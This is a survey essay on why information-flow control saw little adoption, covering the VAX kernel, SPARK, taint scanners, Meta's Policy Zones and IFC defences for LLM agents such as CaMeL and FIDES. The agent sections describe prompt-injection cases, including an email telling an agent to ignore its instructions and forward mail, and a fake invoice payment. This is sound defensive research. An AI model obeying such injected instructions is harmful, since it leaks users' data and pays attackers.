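Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled its VAX security kernel, a small operating-system core for VAX computers and the best-documented attempt to sell an A1 system. Like NetTop, the kernel used virtual machines, so customers could keep their existing operating systems and programs instead of rewriting them with labels. The annotation burden therefore can't explain why the product failed.

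Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full testing at outside sites didn't begin until late 1989. The kernel contained almost 50,000 executable statements. The team never finished the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines. The builders still believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and they described the outside tests as highly successful. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 without putting the kernel on sale.

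Lipner, who managed the group responsible for VAX/SVS, said he cancelled it because the market was too small and shipping it would have meant living with an unprofitable product. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. Lipner knew the business case, but he was also defending his own decision. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) discusses what can be learned from the project's design and verification.

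The builders also blame export controls. These applied to operating systems at B3 and A1 and would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. They reduced the possible market, but they can't explain why demand inside the United States didn't justify the product.

The long development caused other problems. By the time of the outside tests, the VAX models the kernel ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. The builders were also offering "an A1 timesharing system in a world that had largely moved to work stations". Digital had plans to fix these problems but doubted that sales would repay the cost.

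Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would open up at most 5% more of the market than B3. Because labels and export controls were mandatory at both levels, the estimate suggests that customers would pay little for the additional proof, but it doesn't show how much they valued the labels.

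MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proofs and evaluation made products expensive and late, buyers chose newer and cheaper systems, and low sales then raised the cost per copy. On this account, the small market Lipner describes and the missing features are parts of the same process. I find this more convincing than blaming either one alone, though nobody tested how well an up-to-date A1 system would have sold. The government might have broken the circle by promising a large purchase in advance, but it set standards without guaranteeing enough sales.

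### Who pays for labels and who suffers the leak

Economists' general explanation for weak security markets is externalities, costs that fall on people outside the decision. Suppose that labelling a program costs its developer $200,000 and prevents leaks that would cost $1 million, of which customers and the public would bear $900,000. The developer saves only $100,000 by adding labels, so it has no financial reason to add them.

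Customers could solve this by paying extra for the safer program, but only if they can recognise it. If a labeled program and an unlabeled one look the same, a developer who spends the $200,000 can't charge more than a competitor who merely claims to be secure.

Some evidence from the Orange Book period supports the second part of the argument. The National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991) reported that familiarity with the criteria was uneven among manufacturers, managers, auditors, insurers and users. A rating can't raise a product's price if buyers don't know what it means. Ratings may also have been a poor guide to security. The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s, and Lipner writes that products evaluated in those years withstood attacks no better than others.

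The military market is harder to explain by externalities and invisible quality. The armed forces were protecting their own secrets, so they would suffer much of the harm from a leak. They also had a rating scheme designed to be simple enough for an average program manager to use. If externalities and invisible quality were the main obstacles, labels should have sold best there, yet agencies still waived their requirements.

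One possible answer is that the same problem arises inside a government. A manager who buys a computer system is responsible for its price and delivery date, while a leak may harm another department years later. The early funding history fits this idea. The Air Force stopped funding its secure-computer research in 1976, and MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that its leaders may have seen computer security as a problem for the whole Department of Defense. Lipner instead attributes the decision to some senior officials' belief that industry would solve any problem worth solving.

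Banks are another difficult case for the externality argument. They were very concerned about security and lost money themselves when it failed, but they cared more about unauthorised changes to data than about disclosure. They also had no equivalent of military clearances. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, users outside the military wanted features like those in C1 and C2. Likewise, according to *What to Do?*, a slide from a talk on security, the Orange Book "doesn't protect the right things".

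The banks' choice shows that the government had defined labeled products around its own main concern, which was disclosure. The banks may still have had a use for IFC, since it can also protect data from untrusted changes. In commercial software, demand for IFC was probably lower because the people whose data leaks are often not the customers. That can't be the whole explanation, because buyers with much to lose also turned the products down.

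### Where flow checking did sell or spread

Several narrower forms of flow checking have regular users. Cross-domain products, which control access or transfers between networks at different security levels, are the closest descendants of the Orange Book systems. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TVE Trusted Multilevel Computing Solution* describes a product that shows several security levels in separate windows on one computer. Each level runs in its own virtual machine, so its applications need no labels.

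General Dynamics advertises the product's place on a US government list of cross-domain systems and the savings from using fewer computers and networks. These are a vendor's claims, but they show what it expects buyers to care about. The Air Force panel had hoped for similar savings in 1972. SCOMP also survived in this specialised market, and BAE Systems was still selling an updated version in 2014.

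SELinux has spread much further, although mostly in a weaker form. Lipner judged in 2014 that customers used the mandatory controls in Red Hat's version and in Oracle's Trusted Solaris mainly for specialised national security work. But Red Hat supplies an SELinux policy with its ordinary Linux system, and Android phones enforce one written by Google and the phone makers. These policies mainly confine programs to the files and services they need, and most users never write a label.

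SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada for high-assurance software, comes closer to full IFC. Aerospace and defence companies use it for systems whose failure could kill people. A programmer can state which outputs of a procedure may depend on which inputs:

```
procedure Charge (Balance : in out Integer;
                  Price   : in Integer;
                  Shown   : out Integer)
with Depends => (Balance => (Balance, Price),
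                 Shown   => Price);
```

The last line allows the amount shown to depend only on the price. If the procedure set `Shown` to zero whenever `Balance` was negative, the checker would report this implicit flow as an undeclared dependency. SPARK's users do write annotations, but they work in industries where regulators or customers already demand detailed evidence that software is correct. The same contracts also help find ordinary programming mistakes.

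Cryptographers use flow checking to prevent timing leaks. Code that handles a key should not branch on the key or use it to choose a memory address, because either can change how long the code takes. One common test marks the key as uninitialised memory and runs the program under Valgrind, a debugging tool. Valgrind already reports branches and addresses that depend on uninitialised data, so the programmer only has to mark the key.

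This "constant-time" rule also avoids much of the trouble with implicit flows, because the checker rejects any branch that depends on a secret, whereas an IFC checker must work out what the branch might reveal later. The rule would be far too strict for an email client, but it suits encryption routines, which are short and can usually do without such branches. The practice arose without a purchasing rule. Researchers had published attacks that recovered keys from timing, which gave library developers a specific failure to avoid.

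Taint analysis has had the widest commercial success. Code scanners use it to find untrusted input that reaches a database query or a system command, and following only explicit flows keeps false alarms down. A vendor can list the sources and sinks of a popular web framework once and supply the list to every customer. Customers can add their own sources and sinks, but they can get results before writing any annotations.

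Some of these customers have outside reasons to buy a scanner. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, requires companies to review their own code for vulnerabilities before release, but it doesn't require noninterference or even taint analysis. Schoepe points out that taint tracking lacks formal foundations, which leaves its guarantees unclear. The popularity of taint tracking despite this suggests that most buyers want help finding known types of flaw and don't need a guarantee that every flow is safe.

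| Case | Property checked | Who supplies the policy | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain products | Separation of security levels | Government and vendor | Government approval |
| Ready-made SELinux policies | Limits on each program | System vendor | Usually none on the user |
| SPARK | Dependencies between inputs and outputs | Programmer | Safety and security certification |
| Constant-time checks | Secrets don't affect branches or addresses | Tool, with keys marked by the programmer | Published attacks |
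| Taint analysis in scanners | Untrusted input reaching dangerous operations | Scanner vendor, with additions by customers | Sometimes an industry standard |

A purchasing mandate helps, but constant-time checking and most use of SELinux spread without one. Avoiding annotations isn't essential either, since SPARK was adopted even though it requires them. All five check a narrower property than noninterference for a whole application, and in four of them someone other than the application programmer supplies most of the policy. A database injection looks much the same in every company's code, so one vendor can describe it for thousands of customers, but only the company itself can say which employees may see a salary or when a medical record may leave a system.

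These are all successes, and narrow tools can fail too, so the pattern doesn't prove that a ready-made policy is enough. The pattern does fit the Orange Book's history, in which the government wrote a policy for its own clearances that other buyers had little reason to adopt. A company that writes its own software, holds large amounts of personal data and pays the penalties for misusing it bears more of the cost of a leak and doesn't have to persuade an outside buyer. This helps explain why Meta built a flow-control system for itself.

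## Information-flow control deployed at Meta

Meta uses a form of IFC called Policy Zones, built into its web servers and data warehouse, to enforce purpose limitation, the principle that a company may use personal data only for the purposes it has stated. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required this since 2018.

Facebook once gave advertisers and its "people you may know" feature phone numbers that users had supplied to secure their accounts. The technology news site Motherboard recalled this in 2022, when it published parts of a leaked document that Facebook's privacy engineers had written a year earlier. The engineers wrote that the company couldn't confidently promise "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected it to, and compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. Facebook replied that the document left out its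 existing controls and did not show that the company was breaking the law.

### Why separate checks did not scale

If someone enters their religion on Facebook Dating, Meta may use it to suggest matches, but not to personalise other Facebook products. The server writes the profile to a log, one job copies the log into the data warehouse, and other jobs use that copy to build tables and train models. The restriction has to follow the data through all of these steps.

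The simplest control is an `if` statement before each use of the data. In its introduction to Policy Zones, Meta calls this approach fragile because people must keep auditing the code to confirm that every check is still present and correct. Access control lists specify who may open a whole dataset, so engineers have to store data for different purposes separately, but at Meta the same code often processes data for several purposes. Someone also has to update the permissions whenever a job copies data from one dataset to another.

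Meta then added data lineage, a map of which datasets feed which others. Meta's post on lineage describes one of the tools that builds the map, which samples the data entering and leaving a web request and looks for matches. If a user enters "Buddhist" and the word appears in a log record, the tool reports a flow with high confidence. But if the program turns a list of two religions into `count: 2`, nothing matches, and a human reviewer may have to decide whether this is a flow. Meta also analyses source code, but this produces false alarms about code that never runs.

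Lineage shows where data has gone but doesn't stop it from going there. People still had to audit individual datasets, and Meta has millions. Meta therefore adopted IFC, which can block a flow as it happens, and kept lineage mainly to find where labels are needed.

### The banana example

Meta explains Policy Zones with an invented rule that banana data may be used for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. A simplified version of its example looks like this:

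```
1   handle BananaRequest:
2       b := read from BananaDB
3       write b to logB
4       write b to logC
```

Suppose the smoothie team uses `logB` and the banana bread team uses `logC`. An engineer first attaches the label `BANANA_DATA` to the database. Policy Zones then reports a violation on line 2, because it has no information about what the request will use the data for.

The engineer next puts the same label on `BananaRequest`, which creates a "zone" around it. Policy Zones follows the request as it runs and reports violations on lines 3 and 4, since neither log has the label. It is still in logging mode, so it doesn't block them, and the website keeps working.

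The engineer has three ways to resolve a violation:

- **Label the sink** if the use is allowed. Here `logB` gets the label `BANANA_DATA`, and any code that reads the log must then follow the banana rules too.
- **Block the flow** if the use isn't allowed. Here the engineer deletes line 4.
- **Reclassify the flow** if no banana data actually reaches the sink. The engineer marks it as permitted, and the sink stays unlabeled.

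Once no violations remain, the engineer switches the zone to enforcement. If a developer later adds a write to an unlabeled `logD`, Policy Zones blocks it.

Logging mode records only the flows that occur while it is on, so a rarely used feature may fail for the first time after enforcement begins. The two-stage release that Austin and Flanagan proposed has the same limitation.

A zone can also cover part of a request. If a breakfast request calls `makeBananaSmoothie()`, the zone can start at that function and include everything it calls. The rest of the request stays outside the zone, which limits label creep.

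The option to reclassify suggests that a zone works much like a label on a process. Policy Zones apparently reports any write from inside a zone to an unlabeled sink, even if the value has nothing to do with bananas. This causes false alarms but also catches implicit flows. Policy Zones therefore seems to count as full adoption, in the sense used here, where Meta enforces it. This is an inference from Meta's description, which doesn't prove noninterference. Meta still relies on the older checks in systems that don't yet support Policy Zones.

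### Checking queries in the data warehouse

Meta's data warehouse stores data for analytics and for training AI models. Most jobs there use SQL, a database language in which a query names the tables it reads and writes. In a 2025 post, Meta describes a job that reads data about messages, such as delivery times, and counts how many messages each user sends per day. In simplified form:

```
INSERT INTO messages_sent
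SELECT day, sender, COUNT(*)
FROM message_metadata
GROUP BY day, sender
```

The source table, `message_metadata`, has the label `MESSAGING_DATA`. Policy Zones handles the query in four steps:

1. A parser intercepts the query and extracts its inputs, its outputs and what it does to the data.
2. A central policy service collects the restrictions on every source table. It checks that they allow the job's purpose and that `messages_sent` also has the label `MESSAGING_DATA`. For some data it also checks that the job has confirmed users' consent.
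3. If the flow is allowed, the policy service issues a cryptographically signed token that records the decision.
4. The program that runs the query presents the token when it opens the tables, and a separate permission service verifies it before granting access.

The permission service is older than Policy Zones. It used to receive separate requests to read table A and write table B, with nothing to connect them. The token now shows that the policy service has examined the whole flow, and the signature prevents a job from forging an approval.

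Information flow is much easier to check in SQL than in an ordinary programming language. Because a query's inputs and outputs are explicit, Policy Zones can check the flow once instead of following every row. Meta uses a similar approach for AI training. A training job takes on the label of the data it reads and passes that label to the model it produces, so a spam filter trained on messaging data also carries the `MESSAGING_DATA` label.

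Some warehouse jobs include ordinary code, which the SQL parser can't analyse. For these, Meta has added checks where the code reads and writes data, and tries to match the reads with later writes. Where it can't trace the connection, it stores the data separately, the practice that Policy Zones was supposed to replace.

Meta's figures for 2025 are far larger than those for any research system. It says that the warehouse version of Policy Zones:

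- controls access to millions of datasets;
- analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of different queries;
- handles hundreds of separate policy requirements for any given flow;
- performs trillions of user consent checks an hour.

These figures show that Meta can run flow checks on a very large amount of work. To judge how well the checks protect people, we would need to know what share of personal data is labeled correctly, how often Policy Zones blocks real misuse, and how many violations engineers reclassify. Meta's posts give none of these numbers.

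### What adoption took

Meta spent several years listing its datasets, describing their structure and labeling their contents before it could trace its data. Software now does some of this work by guessing what a dataset holds, but each new requirement can still involve many teams, because the owners of the affected code and data have to help. Meta says a single requirement may take hundreds or thousands of engineers to implement and audit. By comparison, the port of Servo protected one kind of secret with 77 new lines of code. Meta's experience supports the suspicion that small ports are a poor guide to the effort needed to control personal data throughout a company.

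Meta says that the first annotation tools were overly complex and that engineers had trouble labelling their data properly, which led to more cleanup later.

Existing software was also an obstacle. Connecting Policy Zones to Meta's main systems took years, partly because those systems use several programming languages. Collecting lineage data went slowly when Meta asked each system's team to do it, and faster once a central group had written shared libraries for the task.

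The run-time overhead of Policy Zones was at first "prohibitively high" in Meta's busiest systems. Engineers simplified the labels and the rules for comparing them, and changed the programming languages themselves to pass zone information between functions. Meta reports a tenfold improvement in computational efficiency but doesn't give the slowdown before or after, so we can't compare Policy Zones with the trackers that Brant and colleagues surveyed. Meta evidently accepts the remaining overhead, at least with checks on requests and queries instead of on every operation.

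Meta's original policy language could express complicated rules, including most of the special cases, but engineers found it very difficult to work out why the system had blocked a flow. Meta therefore replaced it with plain labels that have no hierarchy, a remedy similar to the one Gouni and Aldrich proposed. Meta's experience is some of the best evidence that ordinary programmers struggle with complex flow policies. A debugging tool called Dr. Policy Zone now explains each error and suggests fixes, using generative AI to simplify the explanation. Meta says the errors can still be "quite tricky".

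Simpler rules meant more exceptions, and Meta relies on reclassification to stop label creep. In the warehouse, each label has its own conditions for reclassifying data. These can include differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to hide any one person's contribution, or a routine review by a human expert.

Meta uses the word "reclassification" both for real releases of information, such as noisy statistics based on private messages, and for false alarms, such as a log that never received any banana data. The releases are like the declassifications in Jif programs. A total count of reclassifications would therefore not measure how much restricted data leaves its zone.

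Meta first focused on making the technology correct and left the tools for later. Its advice to others is "Build tools; they are required." Before a new label takes effect, Meta's tools now simulate which existing jobs would break. Engineers suspend those jobs' flows and work through the list until every job complies. Meta says the tools have reduced engineering effort "by orders of magnitude", but doesn't explain how it measured this. In their conference talk *Using GenAI to Accelerate Privacy Implementations*, Gunasekaran and Kirti (2025) described using generative AI to help developers make decisions at every step.

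Meta probably ran into these difficulties despite knowing the research. Lucas Waye, one of the engineers on the project, earned his doctorate under Stephen Chong, who helped build SIF. The abstract of Waye's talk *Policy Zones* (2025) lists label creep, reclassification and keeping labels consistent across different systems among the design challenges.

### Three designs that did not work

Marsala (2025), another Meta engineer, described three of the project's early designs in the talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*. The designs had seemed sound and had let Meta build the system faster, but Meta later found "several gaps" in them and had to redesign its systems. The talk's abstract doesn't specify the gaps, though Meta's engineering posts suggest some of them.

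The "set it and forget it" approach passed policies automatically from each service to the next, all the way down the chain. The likely problem is label creep, where a shared service reads restricted data once for a minor reason and everything downstream becomes restricted, even if it contains none of that data. Automatic propagation could also break working products whose owners had never heard of the policy. The current warehouse tools add a missing label automatically only when the engineer's intention is clear from context, and otherwise prompt the engineer.

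"One size fits all" used a single policy for every purpose-limitation requirement. This sounds like the "monolithic" annotation system that Meta says it abandoned. When data under several requirements was combined, the annotations conflicted, and engineers found the conflicts hard to resolve. A single policy also makes gradual rollout difficult, because one requirement may be ready for enforcement while another is still in logging mode. Meta now keeps the description of the data separate from the rules, and has separate rules for each requirement.

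"Run checks everywhere" put the privacy checks on the servers for every data store, at a single point that all callers had to pass through. Applications could not avoid the check, and their programmers did not have to add it. But a data store may lack the information needed to make the decision. The warehouse's permission service could identify who wanted to read table A, but not that the same job would later write the results to table B. Allowing every authorised read would miss misuse, while refusing reads whose purpose the service couldn't determine would block legitimate work.

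The current warehouse design still checks every access at a central point, but each request now carries a token describing the flow it belongs to. If this explanation is right, the earlier central check failed because it lacked information about the flow, and a central check can work when it has that information. An LLM agent's tool calls also all pass through one program, so a check there would need the same kind of information.

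### What made Meta pay

Meta reports some version of every problem used to explain low adoption, except weak demand. It kept going despite these problems, so its reasons for doing that matter as much as its technical solutions.

In *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy*, Protti (2025), the Meta executive responsible for privacy compliance, writes that the company's privacy infrastructure is "due, in large part" to its 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Meta agreed to pay a $5 billion fine and had 180 days to set up an organisation to overhaul its privacy programme. An independent assessor also had to look for weaknesses in the programme. The first assessment, as reported in Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), called for stronger safeguards that made more use of automation.

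This is unusually direct evidence of a cause, but Protti doesn't say that the settlement required IFC. A company could respond to it with more reviewers and stricter access lists. The settlement explains why Meta had to improve its controls, and Meta's account of why point checks failed explains why it chose IFC. The leaked document indicates that European and other privacy laws added to the pressure. Under the GDPR, Meta could face fines of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue, and penalties on this scale reduce the externality.

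Protti also says the infrastructure lets Meta release products faster. This is plausible, since Meta would otherwise have to repeat its audits whenever code changed, but he was writing to publicise the programme and gave no comparison.

The cost of Policy Zones is hard to determine because the reported figures also cover other work. Protti reports more than $8 billion spent on privacy since 2019, but this covers the whole programme, including staff reviews and product features. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) says that the company had assigned over 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its infrastructure for data protection. That figure isn't limited to Policy Zones either, and Meta published it while disputing new FTC accusations.

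The FTC viewed the results less favourably, alleging that the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme and that these posed substantial risks to the public. The accusations concern the whole programme, so they don't show that Policy Zones failed, but they are a reason not to treat Meta's spending as proof of good protection. Everything known about how well Policy Zones works comes from Meta, which has an interest in persuading regulators that its controls are effective. Its engineers' accounts of failed designs are more credible than its general claims of success, because the engineers gain little from inventing mistakes.

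Meta appears to have kept Policy Zones. Its *Privacy progress update*, which covers events in 2025, still describes the system as applying across Meta's infrastructure. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) presents the wider set of privacy tools as a foundation for generative AI products too.

Few companies are in Meta's position. Meta maintains its own web programming language and many of the libraries its teams share, so a central group could add flow checks in places that thousands of developers already used. Meta could also order those developers to cooperate. A smaller company might have the same legal duties but much less control over its software, and fewer products to spread the cost of integration across.

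## Why LLM agents might lower the cost

Few companies control their software as Meta does, but one that builds its own LLM agent has similar control on a smaller scale. The model can act only through an ordinary program, which can check every action before carrying it out.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer describes some tools to it, such as functions that read an inbox or send an email, and runs it in a loop:

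```
1   history := instructions and user's request
2   repeat
3       reply := model(history)
4       if reply requests a tool call then
5           result := run the tool
6           add the request and result to history
7       else show reply to the user and stop
```

If the model asks to send an email, the email isn't sent until the program reaches line 5. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application decides whether to run the tool. A check just before line 5 therefore covers every tool and every task. In the Java email client, by contrast, data could leave through any line that wrote to a log, a file or the network.

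The loop also has the information about flows that Meta's early central check apparently lacked. It supplies everything the model reads and receives every request the model makes, so it can connect the two.

### Prompt injection as an information flow

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe prompt injection as an agent following instructions in data it was meant only to read. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward a message to an attacker. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may obey either.

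In IFC terms, untrusted data has reached a powerful sink. The same kind of flow occurs when text from a web form reaches a database query, but a program can clean that text reliably because database commands have a fixed grammar, whereas an injected instruction can be worded in any way. Developers train models to ignore such instructions and use classifiers to detect them, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites a study in which attacks got past more than a dozen of these defences.

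IFC records where text came from and limits what the text can influence, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Those limits must cover the values in a tool call as well as the choice of tool. In an example from Girrens and Wang (*SPA*, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent follows the right steps, but the account number on the invoice belongs to an attacker.

### CaMeL: plan before reading

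Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but never the results of tool calls, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The other, a "quarantined" model, processes untrusted text but has no tools.

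Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, give an example of such a plan. In simplified form:

```
1   messages := read_channel("general")
2   address := ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", messages)
3   send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. If someone has posted an injection in the channel, the quarantined model may follow it on line 2, but it can only return a value for `address` and can't add a step to the plan.

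Separating the models would not stop line 3 from sending the message to an attacker's address. So before the interpreter runs a tool, it calls that tool's policy, a Python function that checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call. A policy could block any recipient whose address came from the channel, but it would also block Bob's real address, which came from the channel too.

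CaMeL tracks some implicit flows. For example, if a plan branches on a secret, the interpreter can block an email inside that branch. But Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no proof of noninterference, and they show that it can miss information revealed by a branch the plan skips, a problem Austin and Flanagan studied in 2009.

### FIDES: hide what would change the label

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planner can choose one step at a time. The loop keeps a single label for the whole history, which covers both trust and permitted readers. When text enters the history, the loop joins the text's label with the history's label. The model's next request gets the resulting label because it could depend on anything in the history. The history's label is therefore similar to the *pc* label inside a secret branch.

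On its own, this rule would make the agent nearly useless, because a single untrusted email would make the history Untrusted and the loop would block every action that requires a trusted decision. FIDES avoids this by comparing labels before it adds a tool's result to the history. If part of the result has a more restrictive label than the history, FIDES stores that part in memory and shows the planner only a variable name, such as `#email_1.body`. The planner can use the name in a later tool call, and the loop substitutes the contents just before running the tool.

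When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to the history and changes the label. Or it can ask a quarantined model a question and have the answer stored in another variable. The planner can limit that answer to a fixed set of choices. For example, if a user wants a calendar event created if any of three emails proposes a meeting, the quarantined model answers only yes or no, and the planner inspects the answer. An attacker may be able to force the wrong answer, but one bit is too small to contain an instruction. A policy can therefore allow the planner to act on the answer, which amounts to a built-in form of endorsement.

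FIDES protects secrets less completely than noninterference would. It tracks secret data into the arguments of tool calls, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about that data. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive. By the definition of full adoption used here, FIDES's protection of secrets is closer to taint tracking.

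### Five tools and twelve labels

Imagine an office assistant with five tools. Its developer uses two trust labels, Trusted and Untrusted, and two secrecy labels, Public and Private.

| Tool | Labels on the result | Conditions for a call |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Untrusted, Private | None |
| `read_calendar` | Trusted, Private | None |
| `search_web` | Untrusted, Public | The query is Public |
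| `send_email` | Default | The decision and recipient are Trusted |
| `pay_invoice` | Default | The decision, payee and amount are Trusted |

The web search needs a condition because it sends the query to an outside company. The last two tools return only a confirmation, so the developer leaves their results at the default, Trusted and Public. The developer lets `send_email` carry private text, assuming that a user who chose the recipient meant to send it.

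The user asks the assistant to summarise today's emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, whose address is in the request. Under a FIDES-style loop, the labels work like this:

| Step | What the loop does | History afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Adds it to the history | Trusted, Public |
| `read_inbox()` | Stores the emails as `#emails` | Trusted, Public |
| Ask the quarantined model to summarise `#emails` | Stores the answer as `#summary`, labeled Untrusted and Private | Trusted, Public |
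| `send_email(manager, #summary)` | Finds that the decision and recipient are Trusted, and sends the email | Trusted, Public |

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction for the assistant to pay a fake invoice. The planner never reads the email, so the email doesn't prompt it to call `pay_invoice`. The quarantined model reads it but can't call any tools. If the planner had inspected the emails instead, the history would have become Untrusted, and the loop would have blocked both the payment and the summary that the user asked for.

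The attacker can still spoil the summary, which might leave out an important message or describe the fake invoice to the manager as urgent. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A stricter policy could require the body of an email to be Trusted as well, but then the assistant could never send a summary of untrusted emails without approval.

Harmless requests can also fail. If the user asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice from the inbox, the payee and amount are Untrusted, so the loop blocks the payment. If the planner inspects the calendar to find a free day for lunch, the history becomes Private, so the loop blocks a web search for restaurants because the query might contain details from the calendar.

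The policy consists of 12 labels, six on results and six on calls. This count is illustrative, since a real assistant would probably have more tools and need finer distinctions. For instance, if outsiders can send calendar invitations, the titles of those events should be Untrusted. Still, 12 is far fewer than the roughly one thousand annotated lines in the SIF applications. The comparison makes the assistant look better than it should, because the Jif compiler checked the applications' own code, while the loop does not check that each tool does what its description claims.

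### What happens to the old obstacles

Developers have less to annotate because they label tools instead of variables. More importantly, the same 12 labels cover every request. An agent in effect writes a new program for each task, but it needs no new labels, whereas a programmer who adds a feature to a Jif application has to label the new code. Kolluri and colleagues argue that two general policies are enough for most practical situations. One requires consequential actions to come from a trusted decision, and the other lets data go only to people who may read it. Their main evidence is that these policies were enough for two benchmarks.

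Existing code is also less of an obstacle, because the tools don't have to change. Costa and colleagues labeled tools' results using small wrappers, some of which worked for many tools. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) puts checks in gateways for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Its system can start work before anyone has labeled every tool. Results from an unlabeled tool count as "unknown" and can move freely until they affect a call whose policy depends on the missing label. The system then uses an approved procedure to assign a label, or refuses the call.

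Developers can also reuse older research. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds agents on LIO, an existing IFC library, and treats the two-model arrangement as one way to use the library. A secondary agent that has read untrusted data can keep using tools, because the labels restrict which calls it can make.

When the loop denies a call, the error message goes to the model instead of a programmer, and the model can try another plan. In APPA, a denial lists possible remedies, such as completing a required step first or getting permission for that one call. CaMeLoT checks a plan before any tool runs and, if the check fails, sends the planner a plain-language explanation so it can repair the plan. Kolluri and colleagues give the planner the policies in advance, so it can avoid many denials.

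Replanning doesn't always work. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting actions that the policy had already blocked. Replanning also carries a security risk, because a denial can depend on secret or untrusted data and reveal something about it. Girrens and Wang therefore call their planner only once per request and don't return denials to it. This prevents the planner from adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes, but the task fails if the first plan is unacceptable.

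An LLM agent can ask the user about exceptions as they arise, whereas a Jif programmer decides in advance which releases are safe. The office assistant can show the user the account number on the invoice and ask whether to pay. The user may know who the supplier is, which no label can record in advance.

The number of approvals a user must give depends heavily on what the agent asks them to approve. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email with ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted decision. The user has to approve ten calls if the planner reads the email without endorsement, but only one approval is needed if the user endorses the email first. That single approval would also cover any injection hidden among the tasks, so the user has to read the whole email carefully. For secrets, Kolluri and colleagues chose to ask about each call, because whether a release is appropriate depends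 heavily on the situation.

People who approve too many requests stop reading them. Many agents already cause this problem without IFC. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, lets its agent read without permission but asks the user to approve other actions. An agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when a call would break a policy. IFC could therefore save users work, which few earlier forms of it could do. The saving applies only to approvals requested for security, since labels don't stop a model from misunderstanding the task.

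Checking labels should add very little time, because the loop compares only a few labels before each tool call, while the model usually takes seconds to produce its next reply. This is an estimate, since none of these systems' evaluations reports the time spent on the checks alone. The larger overhead comes from the designs built around the labels. Costa and colleagues note that querying the quarantined model adds delay and gives the models more text to process. They had not tried to optimise this, and they suggest combining several questions into one.

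The biggest change may be greater demand for information-flow control. OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection as the most significant risk for agents, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. A company whose assistant pays a fake invoice loses its own money, so less of the loss falls on outsiders. A buyer can also test the attack easily by sending the assistant a malicious email. Seeing it work could increase demand for defences, as published timing attacks did among cryptographers.

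However, a visible threat won't necessarily create demand for IFC. Buyers may settle for a classifier that catches most known injections and never blocks a legitimate payment. Many made a similar choice when they bought taint-tracking scanners that gave no guarantee.

### Policies still need authors

Someone has to label data to show whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. Costa and colleagues assume that these labels already exist or that software can infer them. In their tests, they inferred the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, though they acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. For trust, they labeled a field Untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't do that because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

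A company's documents are even harder to label. The developer of the office assistant could label a whole inbox Private, but an assistant for a large company might need labels showing which of thousands of files each employee may share. Labelling on that scale took Meta years. An agent's loop makes such labels easier to enforce but doesn't produce them.

Mistakes in the policies are also easy to miss. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies, but give no example of this.

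Tool vendors could write many of the labels, much as scanner vendors supply lists of sources and sinks. This would work well for labels that are the same everywhere, such as "untrusted" for web pages, but not for company-specific decisions, such as which suppliers a company may pay. The company would also have to trust the vendor, because CaMeL and FIDES assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy.

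### The history collects labels

A model can combine information from anywhere in its history, and nobody can tell precisely which parts influenced a particular reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists how finely to label that history as an unsolved problem. Using one label for the whole history is safe but leads to label creep, especially in agents with long memories.

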